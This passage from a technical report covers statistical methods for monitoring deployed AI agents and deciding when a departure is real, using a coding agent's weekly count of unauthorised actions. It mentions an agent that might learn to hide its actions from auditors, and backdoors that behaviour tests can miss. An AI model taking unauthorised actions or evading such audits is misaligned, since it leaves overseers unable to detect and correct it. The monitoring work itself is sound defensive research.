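Unauthorised actions may occur in clusters. If the agent finds a password in one customer's files, it might use it in several sessions that week. Suppose actions always come in groups of three, with an average of two groups a week. The average is still 6 actions, but the variance is 18, and 19% of weeks would fall outside the range of 1 to 13. Most of these false alarms would be weeks with no actions.

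Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with infections that spread in bursts. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* measures the extra variation with a variance inflation factor, φ, the total variance of the counts divided by their total mean. In the password example, φ is 3. A range based on the Poisson distribution is too narrow by a factor of about √φ. For large counts, a range meant to cover 95% of observations would cover about 83% if φ were 2 and 67% if it were 4.

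The company cannot estimate φ from two weekly totals, but it can look at the 14 daily counts and at which customers the 12 pilot actions came from. If the actions came from only four customers, the pilot contained four independent events, not 12. The simplest remedy is to count affected customers instead of actions and keep the number of actions as a separate measure of severity.

The range must also change with the number of sessions audited. If k is the number of sessions divided by 20,000, the expected count is 6k and its variance is 6k × (1 + k/2). The company can calculate the ranges in advance:

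| Sessions audited | Expected actions | Central 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0 to 7 |
| 20,000 | 6 | 1 to 13 |
| 40,000 | 12 | 4 to 23 |

Chance variation is proportionally smaller in a larger count, so doubling both ends of the range when the audit doubles in size would make the range too wide. For example, 1 to 13 would become 2 to 26.

For very large counts, by contrast, a theoretical range can be too narrow. If 40,000 sessions a week have access to live systems, the Poisson range is only about 1% on either side, and a public holiday or one new customer could move the count further than that. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* warns that when predictions are based on many cases, even minor errors in the assumptions can put later figures outside the interval. For such signals, the company should base the range on the week-to-week variation it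 has observed.

### Events that have never happened

Some failures are so serious that the company hopes never to see one, such as the agent deleting a customer's database. If the pilot found none in n sessions, the upper 95% limit on the probability per session is the value of p that solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n. Finding no deletions in 40,000 sessions is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 7.5 per 100,000 sessions, or an average of 1.5 deletions per weekly audit. At that rate, 78% of weeks would include at least one deletion, so the pilot alone is not enough reason to treat the first deletion as surprising.

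The safety case can also provide the plausible range. Suppose it includes the claim that the agent deletes a database in no more than one session in a million. The weekly audit should then find at most 0.02 deletions on average, and the probability of finding any is at most about 2%. A single deletion would therefore be outside the 95% range and should trigger a reassessment.

Deriving the range from the claim can also show that the company lacks evidence for it. To support a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, the company would need about three million sessions without a deletion. At 20,000 sessions a week, that would take almost three years. Until then, it needs other reasons to believe the claim, such as access controls that prevent the agent from deleting databases.

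### Ranges that move

A fixed range does not work for a signal that everyone expects to grow. Consider a developer whose newest model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its safety case assumes that this time horizon doubles every three to six months. The plausible range is:

lowest value after m months = 2 hours × 2^(m/6)

highest value after m months = 2 hours × 2^(m/3)

The range is 4 to 8 hours after six months and 8 to 32 hours after twelve. A result of 10 hours would therefore be above the range at six months but within it at twelve. The developer sets the ranges for all dates in advance, as METR did with its forecast for OpenAI's models. If the developer refitted the growth rate after each new model, faster progress would raise the range along with the results.

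The range also widens with time, which limits how long it is useful. Suppose the safety case would fail at 16 hours, a level the top of the range reaches after nine months. From then on, a result could be in range and still be unsafe. The developer should schedule a new evaluation before the ninth month, even if every result so far has been in range.

### Counts that are too low

An unexpectedly low count should also start an investigation, because the monitoring may have failed. In the coding company's audit, finding no unauthorised actions in a week has a probability of only 0.8%, with the pilot's uncertainty included. If this happens, the agent may have improved. But the flagging software may also have stopped working after an update, new auditors may not know what to look for, or a more capable agent might have become better at hiding its actions.

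The audit has to be large enough that a count of zero would be surprising. Even when the rate is known, the probability of a zero count falls below 2.5% only if the expected count is above about 3.7. In a week with 10,000 audited sessions, zero would be within the plausible range, so the company would have to rely on the examples it plants among the sessions to find out whether the audit still works.

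Missing data need a separate rule, since a spreadsheet can easily turn an unfinished audit into a zero. Basson and Polacheck suggested deciding beforehand what to do when fisheries data are missing. For example, managers could calculate the catch limit from data up to the previous year and reduce it by a set penalty for the added uncertainty. The coding company could treat two missed audits in a row as out of range, so that a team couldn't avoid an alarm by failing to collect the data.

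### How wide the range should be

A narrow range causes more false alarms, and a wide one misses more real changes. The table shows the probability that a single week's count sets off the upper alarm.

| Alarm starts at | If the rate is exactly 6 | With the pilot's uncertainty | If the rate has doubled to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 8.4% | 12.5% | 76% |
| 12 actions | 2.0% | 4.8% | 54% |
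| 14 actions | 0.4% | 1.6% | 32% |

With the range of 1 to 13, the company would detect a doubling in its first week only about one time in three. A 95% range is a convention, and there is no reason specific to unauthorised actions to choose a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a false alarm takes two days to check and a missed change could expose customers' passwords, the company should accept more false alarms. If each alarm means taking the product offline, it may want a wider range or a less disruptive first response.

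The two ends of the range need not be equally strict. The company could choose 1 to 11, with alarms at zero and at 12 or more. In a normal week, the total probability of an alarm would be 5.6%, almost all of it at the upper end. False alarms add up over many weeks, so the company also needs a rule for repeated checks.

The staff who understand the data should calculate the range, but whoever is accountable for the safety decision should make the final decision on its width, because that involves weighing the cost of reassessments against the risk to customers. An outside reviewer should be able to reproduce the range from the same data and code, as Japan's scientists did with the southern bluefin tuna catch limit.

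The company should set the range after the pilot and before launch. It should record the data, the formula, the probability of a false alarm, the probability of detecting a doubling, and how it treats missing weeks. It should change the range only after a reassessment or when it changes how it measures the signal.

New data also needs to be tested before it is added to the baseline. EPA's guidance includes methods for comparing two samples when a site periodically updates its background data. The coding company could likewise compare data from its latest six months with the pilot data before combining them. If it added every week without an alarm, a slow increase would become part of the baseline.

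### When good forecasts lead to bad decisions

All of these methods score a model by how well it predicts the monitoring data. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows that the model that predicts best can lead to worse decisions than one that predicts poorly.

In his first example, a manager controls fishing for striped bass and herring while trying to protect cormorants, which eat herring. The manager sees only the bass and the cormorants. Boettiger simulated a true ecosystem with five species and gave the manager two simpler models. Model A predicted bass and cormorant numbers accurately, but the best policy according to Model A led to a steady decline and achieved only 38% of the possible benefit. The observations fell well outside the range Model B predicted, yet its policy was almost as good as the best possible one.

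His second example explains how this can happen. To get the most from a single fish stock over the long run, a manager should keep it near the size at which it grows fastest. One model matched the true growth curve very closely and forecast well, but it put the peak at too small a stock, so following it would lead to overfishing. Another model forecast poorly because its curve was wrong almost everywhere, but it led to the right policy because it put the peak in the right place.

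In Boettiger's simulation of a fishery, learning from data made the outcome worse. The simulated manager started with 99% confidence in the model that gave the right policy, but became almost certain of the other model after one round of comparing forecasts with observations. Catches and fish stocks both fell, even though every later observation matched the forecasts.

An out-of-range trigger would not have helped this manager, because the data stayed where the model predicted. It would have raised an alarm about Model B, even though that model's policy was nearly ideal. Checking whether a signal is inside its range therefore cannot prove that a decision is good or bad. This supports CCSBT's practice of treating an alarm as a reason to investigate before changing the catch limit.

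The objection is strongest against companies that keep choosing whichever model forecasts best. It is weaker against a trigger with a fixed range, which only checks whether the assumptions behind an earlier decision still fit the data. Boettiger's examples are simulations, and he says they cannot show how common the trap is. He expects it to be more common in complex systems that people can only partly observe, which also describes AI agents in use.

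The coding company could make a similar mistake. Its model might correctly predict 6 unauthorised actions a week but be wrong about how much damage each one does. If customers gave the agent access to more valuable systems, the harm could grow while the count stayed between 1 and 13. The company therefore needs to measure harm directly and set a limit on it, as well as count actions.

Boettiger recommends considering a broader set of models and choosing policies that work acceptably under many of them rather than the best policy for one. He adds that managers can escape the trap by trying a policy that is not the best under any of their models, such as catching fewer fish for a while, because this may produce data that reveal the error. He does not recommend this in every case, because it can be costly.

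As a simple experiment, the coding company could have people read sessions that the software did not flag. This would test its model's assumption that these sessions contain almost no unauthorised actions. If people read 500 of them and found none, the 3/n rule would still allow up to 0.6% of unflagged sessions to contain one, or about 120 a week among the 20,000 audited. To show that the software misses no more than about 6 a week, people would have to read roughly 10,000 sessions without finding any.

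## How to decide that a departure is real

The coding company has a plausible range of 1 to 13 unauthorised actions a week, and it will compare each week's count with that range for as long as the agent is in use. A small chance of a false alarm in each comparison adds up to a large chance of at least one over a year. The company can also miss an increase that lasts for months but is too small to push most weekly counts out of range.

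### How false alarms add up

With an alarm at 12 or more actions, the chance of a false alarm in any one week is 2.0% if the rate stays at exactly 6. The chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.020)^52 = 65%

If the company monitors 20 signals with the same false-alarm rate, it should expect about 21 false alarms a year (20 × 52 × 0.020). Signals that move together will produce alarms in bunches, but the yearly average is the same.

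Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use simulated yes-or-no outcomes to show how repeated checks raise the chance of error. The true share of "yes" was 60%, and they calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It met that standard when they checked it once. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it was wrong at least once soon passed 10%. The usual fix is to divide the permitted error among all the checks, but this made the bounds looser than necessary because it ignores that successive checks share most of their data.

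The *average run length* of a rule is the average number of observations until it raises an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real change. If the weeks are independent and the chance of an alarm is p each week, the average run length is 1/p. At the normal rate, the average run length is therefore about 50 weeks for an alarm at 12 or more and about 275 weeks for an alarm at 14 or more.

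### Judging each week separately

Walter Shewhart introduced control charts for factories in the 1920s. The simplest rule for using one uses only the latest observation. In this case, the company raises an alarm if this week's count is 14 or more. False alarms will then be 275 weeks apart on average (the average run length), but only if the true rate is 6 a week and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the actions came in groups of three, as in the earlier password example, the company would get an alarm for a high or low count about every five weeks.

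If the rate doubles to 12, the chance of an alarm is 32% a week and the mean wait is 3.1 weeks. If the rate rises to 9, the chance is only 7.4% a week and the mean wait is 13.5 weeks. At that rate, six months will pass without an alarm about one time in seven.

With 20 signals and an alarm threshold of 14, the company would have about four false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 16 would cut that to about one every two years, but the mean time to detect a doubling would grow to 6.4 weeks.

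### Adding up small excesses

Suppose the next six weekly counts are 8, 9, 10, 9, 11 and 10. Each is in range, but they total 57, and the company expected 36. The standard deviation of a six-week total is √36, or 6, so the total is 3.5 standard deviations above that. If the rate were exactly 6 a week, a total of 57 or more would occur about once in 1,300 six-week periods.

That probability is misleading if someone notices a run of high counts and then chooses the week from which to start adding. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, sets the rule for adding in advance. For the coding company, it could be:

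new sum = old sum + this week's count − 8, or zero if the result is negative

The sum starts at zero, and the company raises an alarm when it reaches 8. In a normal week the count is below 8, so the sum falls or stays at zero. If the rate rises to 9, the sum grows by about 1 a week on average. The six counts above give sums of 0, 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, so the company raises an alarm in the sixth week.

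The number subtracted each week should be between the normal rate and the rate the company most wants to detect. For a normal rate of 6 and a raised rate of r, the best value is:

(r − 6) / ln(r / 6)

This gives 7.4 for an increase to 9 and 8.7 for an increase to 12, so 8 is a reasonable compromise. The alarm level determines how often false alarms occur. The company can calculate the average run length by treating each possible value of the sum as a state and finding the probability of moving between states.

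| True weekly rate | Mean wait, alarm at 14 or more | Mean wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 275 weeks | About 340 weeks |
| 7.5 | 46 weeks | About 25 weeks |
| 9 | 13.5 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| 12 | 3.1 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the single-week rule and detects an increase to 9 about twice as fast. It is slightly worse at catching a sudden, very large increase, because a count of 14 or 15 after a quiet period raises the sum to only 6 or 7. The company can run both rules, but it then has to count the false alarms from both.

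A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. It guarantees only a long average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm.

### Averaging recent weeks

An *exponentially weighted moving average* gives recent weeks more weight than old ones. S. W. Roberts introduced it as a control chart in 1959. With a weight of 0.2 on the latest count:

new average = 0.2 × this week's count + 0.8 × old average

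The average starts at 6. Because it smooths out chance variation, its long-run standard deviation is 0.82, a third of that of a weekly count. An alarm set three standard deviations above 6 has a threshold of 8.45. The six counts produce averages of 6.4, 6.9, 7.5, 7.8, 8.46 and 8.8, so this rule raises an alarm in the fifth week, when the average is just above the threshold.

For data that follow a bell curve, a chart with this weight and limits on both sides has an average run length of more than 500 observations. Small counts are skewed, with high values more common than in a bell curve, so the company should simulate its own data to find the true figure. The chart's main advantage is that the average is easy to read. A manager who sees 8.8 on the chart knows roughly how many unauthorised actions a week the audit has recently found, whereas a cumulative sum of 9 has no such meaning.

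### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Some companies need a stronger guarantee than a long average run length. A regulator might want the chance of ever raising a false alarm to be at most 5%, however often the company looks at the data and whenever it decides to stop. *E-processes* provide this guarantee. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) explains them as a series of bets.

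Someone starts with one unit of money and bets each week that the rate has risen. The bets are fair, or worse than fair, if it has not. For the coding company, a suitable bet compares a rate of 9 with a rate of 6:

new wealth = old wealth × 1.5^(this week's count) × e⁻³

If the rate is 6, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bettor cannot expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a lucky streak:

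probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

With α at 5%, the company raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. Wealth after each of the six weekly counts is 1.3, 2.4, 7.0, 13.4, 58 and 166, so the alarm comes in the fifth week. With α at 1%, wealth has to reach 100, and the alarm comes in the sixth week.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the bettor loses money during a long normal period. After 20 typical weeks at a rate of 6, the bettor's wealth is about 0.00001. If the rate then rises to 9, wealth takes about 22 weeks to reach 20, compared with about 5 weeks if the rate had risen at the start.

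Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard way around this: start a new test every week and raise an alarm when any test does. The chance of an eventual false alarm is no longer limited to α, but the average run length is at least 1/α. With α at 5%, that guarantees an average of only 20 weeks before a false alarm, so the company would need a much smaller α. For the bet above, this procedure is the same as a CUSUM that subtracts 7.4 each week, except that it multiplies instead of adding.

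*Conformal martingales* are a form of betting that does not require a baseline rate. Each week, the company ranks the new count among all the counts so far. If p is the share of weeks with a count at least as high as this one, with ties broken at random, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as nothing changes. One possible bet is:

new wealth = old wealth / (2√p)

A count in the top 1% multiplies wealth by 5, while the lowest count so far can halve it. If the weeks are exchangeable, raising an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α has the same guarantee as before.

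Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise this method because it responds to any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones, and depends heavily on how the data are scored. It also compares the counts only with one another, so it would find nothing if the agent had averaged 9.5 unauthorised actions a week since its launch.

| Rule | Statistic | Guarantee if nothing changes | Alarm in the six-week example |
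|---|---|---|---|
| Single week | Latest count | Average run length of 275 weeks | None |
| CUSUM | Running total of the excess over 8 | Average run length of about 340 weeks | Week 6 |
| Weighted average | Average that favours recent weeks | Average run length, found by simulation | Week 5 |
| E-process | Wealth from betting on a higher rate | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | Week 5 |
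| Conformal martingale | Wealth from betting on high ranks | At most α chance of ever raising an alarm | Depends on the earlier weeks |

The weeks in the last column are not a ranking of the rules, because each rule has a different false-alarm rate.

### When the baseline is uncertain

All of these calculations except the conformal one assume that the normal rate is exactly 6 a week, but the company estimated that rate from only 12 actions in two weeks. The earlier formula for larger audits includes this uncertainty. For a six-week total, which covers 120,000 sessions, it gives a variance of 144, so the standard deviation is 12 instead of 6. A total of 57 is then only 1.75 standard deviations above the expected total, and the chance of a total that high is about 6%. The six counts are therefore very strong evidence that the rate is above 6, but only weak evidence that it has risen since the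 pilot.

A longer pilot barely narrows the expected range for a single week, but it narrows the range for a total over several weeks much more. If the company had found 120 actions in 20 weeks, the total of 57 would be 3.1 standard deviations above the expected total. A company that wants to detect small, lasting increases should therefore put more effort into its baseline than one that is worried only about sudden jumps.

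Rules that add up evidence also add up any error in the baseline. The pilot results are quite compatible with a true rate of 7.5. At that rate, the single-week rule would raise an alarm about every 46 weeks and the CUSUM about every 25 weeks, even if nothing had changed since the pilot. Those alarms would still be useful because they would show that the rate in the safety case was too low, but they would not be evidence that the agent had changed.

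Podkopaev and Ramdas protect against a poor baseline by comparing a cautious estimate of the new rate with a cautious estimate of the old one. The upper end of the pilot's 95% confidence interval is 10.5 actions a week. The six counts average 9.5, below that limit, so the company would raise no alarm. But a real increase from 6 to 9 actions a week would probably never cause an alarm either.

### Tracking the error rate of a deployed model

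Podkopaev and Ramdas developed their method for machine-learning models whose inputs change after release. Many such changes do no harm, so the test measures whether the model makes more mistakes. Users first choose a tolerance, such as an increase of 5 percentage points in the error rate, and then follow these steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate from labelled data collected before release.
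2. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the error rate in use, with a method that stays valid however often they look.
3. Update the lower bound as new labelled data arrive.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the two bounds are each wrong at most 2.5% of the time, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test allows conditions to keep drifting after release, in which case it tracks the average error rate since the start.

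Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it altered images in batches of 50, repeating this 50 times for each kind of alteration. Their alarm was meant to go off only if errors rose by more than 10 points. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest alteration to a human eye. In a second experiment, they added three levels of artificial fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently set off the alarm. A test for any change in the images would have raised an alarm in the harmless cases too.

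Larger increases in error are also detected sooner on average, as Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show for a related method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*.

The test needs to know which answers were wrong, and finding out usually requires human labour. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce that labour in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* by having a second model label most of the data. They estimate the error rate from the second model's labels, use a small set of human labels to measure how far off that estimate is, and subtract the difference from it. If the second model labels badly, the guarantee against false alarms still holds, but the alarm takes longer to go off.

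Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered questions. At each time step they had one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 they added questions that the model could not answer, and the true average error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the original method. Alarms came sooner when the labelling model was more accurate. In their fastest version, the mean time to an alarm fell from 509 steps with the least accurate labelling model to 450 with the most accurate.

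The 30-step improvement is small compared with the total delay, which was about 300 steps from when the harder questions began, even with a generous setting that allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. Part of the delay comes from tracking the average error rate since the start, because a long good period offsets a recent bad one. If the coding company had 50 weeks at a rate of 6 and the rate then rose to 9, the overall average would take another 50 weeks to reach 7.5. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration. They mention other recent methods that track the current error rate instead, including one by Timans and colleagues (2025).

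The coding company could use the same idea for its audit. Its software could label every session, and people could label a small random sample, including unflagged sessions, to correct the software's mistakes.

### Testing whether a language model's behaviour has changed

Richter and colleagues compare two versions of a language model by giving both the same prompts and having another program score each answer, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ, then bets on the next batch. The bets start with a wealth of 1, and the test raises an alarm if wealth reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. An auditor can run the test by sending prompts to the model, without access to its weights.

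They first tested whether the method could detect any change. They took three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removed their safety training in stages, and saved ten altered versions of each. Even for the versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in nearly 80% of cases with up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared a model with itself, using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

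A test that detects every change is too sensitive for a developer who updates a model often. Richter and colleagues therefore added a tolerance and chose its size by measuring harmless differences. In one case, they used the difference in toxicity scores between Llama 3 and the same model with other sampling settings. They then trained Llama 3 on five unrelated sets of tasks, all of which made it more toxic, and the test detected all five versions. Training on a mixture of describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences caused the largest change, which was larger than the change in a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

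For translation, the tolerance was the change in Llama 3's scores when a few worked examples were added to the prompt. After 100 samples, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs.

Choosing a tolerance is harder than these results may suggest. In two settings where the true difference was within the tolerance, the test raised false alarms in 3 of 24 runs (12.5%). Richter and colleagues calculate that this could happen by chance up to 8.6% of the time, assuming their estimate of the true difference was exact.

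The test works best for detecting whether a model has changed behind an interface, for example after an unannounced update. Because both versions get the same prompts, a change in what users ask will not affect the result. Richter and colleagues say the test can miss a highly isolated change, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The test also needs a reliable score, which nobody yet has for behaviour such as deception or deliberately performing badly on tests.

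### How bank supervisors grade a departure

The rules so far give a yes or no answer. Bank supervisors have used a graded rule for the models banks use to estimate trading losses. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, sets out this rule in its *Application guidance* (2019).

Each day, a bank uses a model to calculate a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Every quarter, it counts the days in the past 12 months (about 250 trading days) on which its actual loss was larger. These days are called exceptions, and a correct model should produce 2.5 of them on average. Four or fewer exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

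The committee chose these boundaries based on how likely each result is for correct and incorrect models. In the table, a model with 97% coverage has too low a loss estimate, so actual losses exceed it on 3% of days.

| True coverage of the model | Green (0 to 4) | Yellow (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
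| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The committee rejected a single threshold because none would work well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one correct model in nine. If they rejected only those with ten or more, they would accept 78% of models with 97% coverage. That error matters because, when losses follow a bell curve, the 99% loss estimate is nearly 25% larger than the 97% one.

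In the yellow zone, supervisors should presume that the bank needs to hold more capital unless the bank shows otherwise. The presumption grows stronger with each exception. In the red zone, the increase is generally automatic, because a correct model would produce ten exceptions only about three times in 10,000.

These probabilities assume that the days are independent. The committee acknowledges that a sudden change in the markets can cause many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason, and it would let supervisors respond differently to these, but only in extraordinary circumstances. The coding company should likewise treat six high weeks caused by one customer's faulty setting as one piece of evidence.

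Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA) uses the same boundaries in its *Internal Models Approach* and calls the middle zone amber. It counts a day as an exception if a bank cannot calculate either the estimate or the actual result. It also limits each trading desk to 12 exceptions at the 99% level and 30 at the 97.5% level in 12 months, so good results on one desk cannot hide a failing model on another.

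The coding company could set two levels in the same way, with a quick check for counts from 12 to 15 and a full reassessment for counts of 16 or more. If the rate is exactly 6 a week, chance alone would trigger about one quick check a year and one full reassessment every 38 years. Including the pilot's uncertainty raises the chance of a count of 16 or more tenfold, to about 0.5% in a given week, which is still small.

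### A trend that two models exceeded

Statistical tests can show that a result does not fit the assumptions, but they often cannot show why. Britain's AI Security Institute had this problem in 2026 with its forecasts of how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks.

The AI Security Institute estimates models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, as METR does for other work, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

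The departure did not depend on any single earlier model. When the institute left out each earlier model in turn, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It was much less certain how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Only six tasks in the set took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time horizon.

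The institute needed harder tests because the models had reached the upper limit of the existing ones, and more data from those would not have settled the question. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

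This result clearly departed from a prediction made in advance, but some of the surprise may have come from an easier test. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended. The models still had no login details, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the error probably does not explain the whole result. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

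By then the institute was less cautious about the trend. It called the rate of progress since April "striking" and said there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The new results make it less likely that the two models' jump in May was isolated. They do not provide a new doubling time, because Zero Energy is a single pass-or-fail test and the institute had reported results on it only for OpenAI's models.

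## How to choose the fixed interval, and how the two rules compare

To find silent changes, the coding company also has to repeat its safety evaluation on a fixed schedule, and it needs to decide how often.

Reliability engineers have long studied this problem in equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. Nakagawa (1980) considered a standby electric generator, whose failure goes unnoticed until someone tests it or the power fails. Testing more often costs more money but shortens the time people might rely on a broken generator.

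### Weighing tests against delay

Suppose an evaluation costs C and the company repeats it every T years. Changes that only an evaluation would reveal occur λ times a year on average, and each one costs the company h for every year it goes undetected. A change is equally likely at any point between two evaluations, so it goes undetected for T/2 on average. The total is:

yearly cost = C / T + λ × h × T / 2

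A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The yearly cost is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

best interval = √(2C / (λh))

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives this interval and notes that a classic formula for reordering stock has the same form. In that formula, the cost of placing an order replaces C, and the cost of storing goods replaces h.

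For the coding company, let C, the cost of an evaluation, be 1. Suppose two such changes occur a year, and a change that went undetected for a whole year would cost as much as 25 evaluations. The best interval is then √(2 / 50) = 0.2 years, or about 10 weeks.

| Interval | Yearly cost of evaluations | Yearly cost of undetected changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 weeks | 5 | 5 | 10 |
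| 21 weeks | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 26 weeks | 2 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| 52 weeks | 1 | 25 | 26 |

The company doesn't need precise inputs. If it overestimated h by a factor of four, it would test every 5 weeks instead of every 10, and its total cost would be only 25% above the minimum. Testing once a year, however, would raise the total cost to 2.6 times the minimum.

Published figures for C are rough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an outside audit with limited access could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one lasting several months could cost $1 million or more. If C is $400,000, the example implies that an undetected change costs $10 million a year. The lighter audits typically take a few weeks to a few months, so a company that repeated one every 10 weeks might have auditors present most of the time. Rerunning an automated test would cost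 much less.

The hardest number to estimate is h, since it includes harm to customers and other people. A company that cannot put a price on this harm can instead limit how much of the time its evaluation is out of date. Nakagawa similarly wanted to limit the probability that the generator had already failed when the power went out. With two changes a year and an evaluation every 10 weeks, the coding company's evaluation would be out of date about 18% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the company would have to repeat the evaluation about every 2.7 weeks.

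### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that losses add up, so two undetected changes cost twice as much as one. If the second change does no further damage, the formula overstates the cost of waiting. The exact condition in *Inspection Policies*, with no extra cost for repairs, is then:

1 − (1 + λT) × e^(−λT) = λC / h

For the coding company, this gives an interval of about 12 weeks. The choice between 10 and 12 weeks hardly matters, because the total costs differ by less than 1%.

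The two formulas differ more when changes are frequent. With 12 changes a year, the simple formula gives about 4 weeks and the exact one about 7. With 25 or more a year, the exact condition has no solution, because each evaluation would go out of date too quickly for its benefit to cover its cost. The company would then need a cheaper test or fewer changes.

The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily. If a change led to a deleted database one week later, a company that ran evaluations every 10 weeks would run one before the deletion only about one time in ten. The company should prevent that kind of harm with access controls, since no affordable schedule would catch it in time.

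Changes may also be more common at some times than at others. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* handles this by treating checks as a continuous flow whose rate can vary. The best rate is:

evaluations per year = √(λh / (2C))

Here λ is the current rate of changes. If changes are four times as common in the month after a major update, the company should test twice as often that month, about every 5 weeks.

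Real evaluations can miss things, and *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for tests that are unreliable and take time. For a simple case, suppose each evaluation detects a change with probability d, independently of earlier attempts. The mean time to detection becomes:

T/2 + T × (1 − d) / d

If d is one half, a change goes undetected for 1.5 intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best interval falls from 10 weeks to 6, and the total yearly cost rises from 10 to about 17. If the company could detect every change by spending twice as much on each evaluation, it should do so and test every 15 weeks, which lowers the yearly cost to about 14. This supports Anthropic's 2024 argument for testing more thoroughly and less often, but only if the extra time improves the tests.

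The independence assumption is optimistic. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, so d was zero for that fault and the tests would have missed it however often they were repeated.

More elaborate methods may add little. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reviews research on when to inspect a single component of a structure. Inspecting at regular times, or whenever the estimated probability of failure passed a fixed threshold, worked about as well as calculating an optimal strategy. However, structural engineers have models of how steel and concrete deteriorate, and AI developers have nothing as reliable for their systems.

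### How monitoring lengthens the interval

If the coding company's monitoring catches three quarters of changes at once, only one change every two years is left for the schedule to find. Reducing λ from 2 to 0.5 doubles the best interval to about 21 weeks and halves the total cost to 5, before the cost of monitoring and of answering its alarms. In general, if monitoring catches a share m of the changes, the best interval is:

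interval without monitoring / √(1 − m)

With m at one half, the interval would be about 15 weeks, and with m at 90%, about 33 weeks.

The company can estimate m only if it keeps running scheduled evaluations. Suppose that in its first few years, monitoring found six changes and evaluations found two more. The estimate of m is 75%, but with only eight changes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. Across that range, the appropriate time between evaluations varies from about 13 weeks to more than a year. The count also leaves out changes that both methods missed, so the true share may be lower. A company with a short record should therefore keep the shorter interval until its evaluations have repeatedly found nothing that monitoring had missed.

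### Comparing the rules on the coding agent

Suppose that every 13 weeks the company runs an evaluation that always detects a change. It also has the single-week trigger, which calls for a reassessment if the audit finds 14 or more unauthorised actions. A change is equally likely to begin in any week of the 13-week cycle, so the scheduled evaluation detects it after 1 to 13 weeks, or 7 on average.

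| What changes | Schedule only | Trigger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
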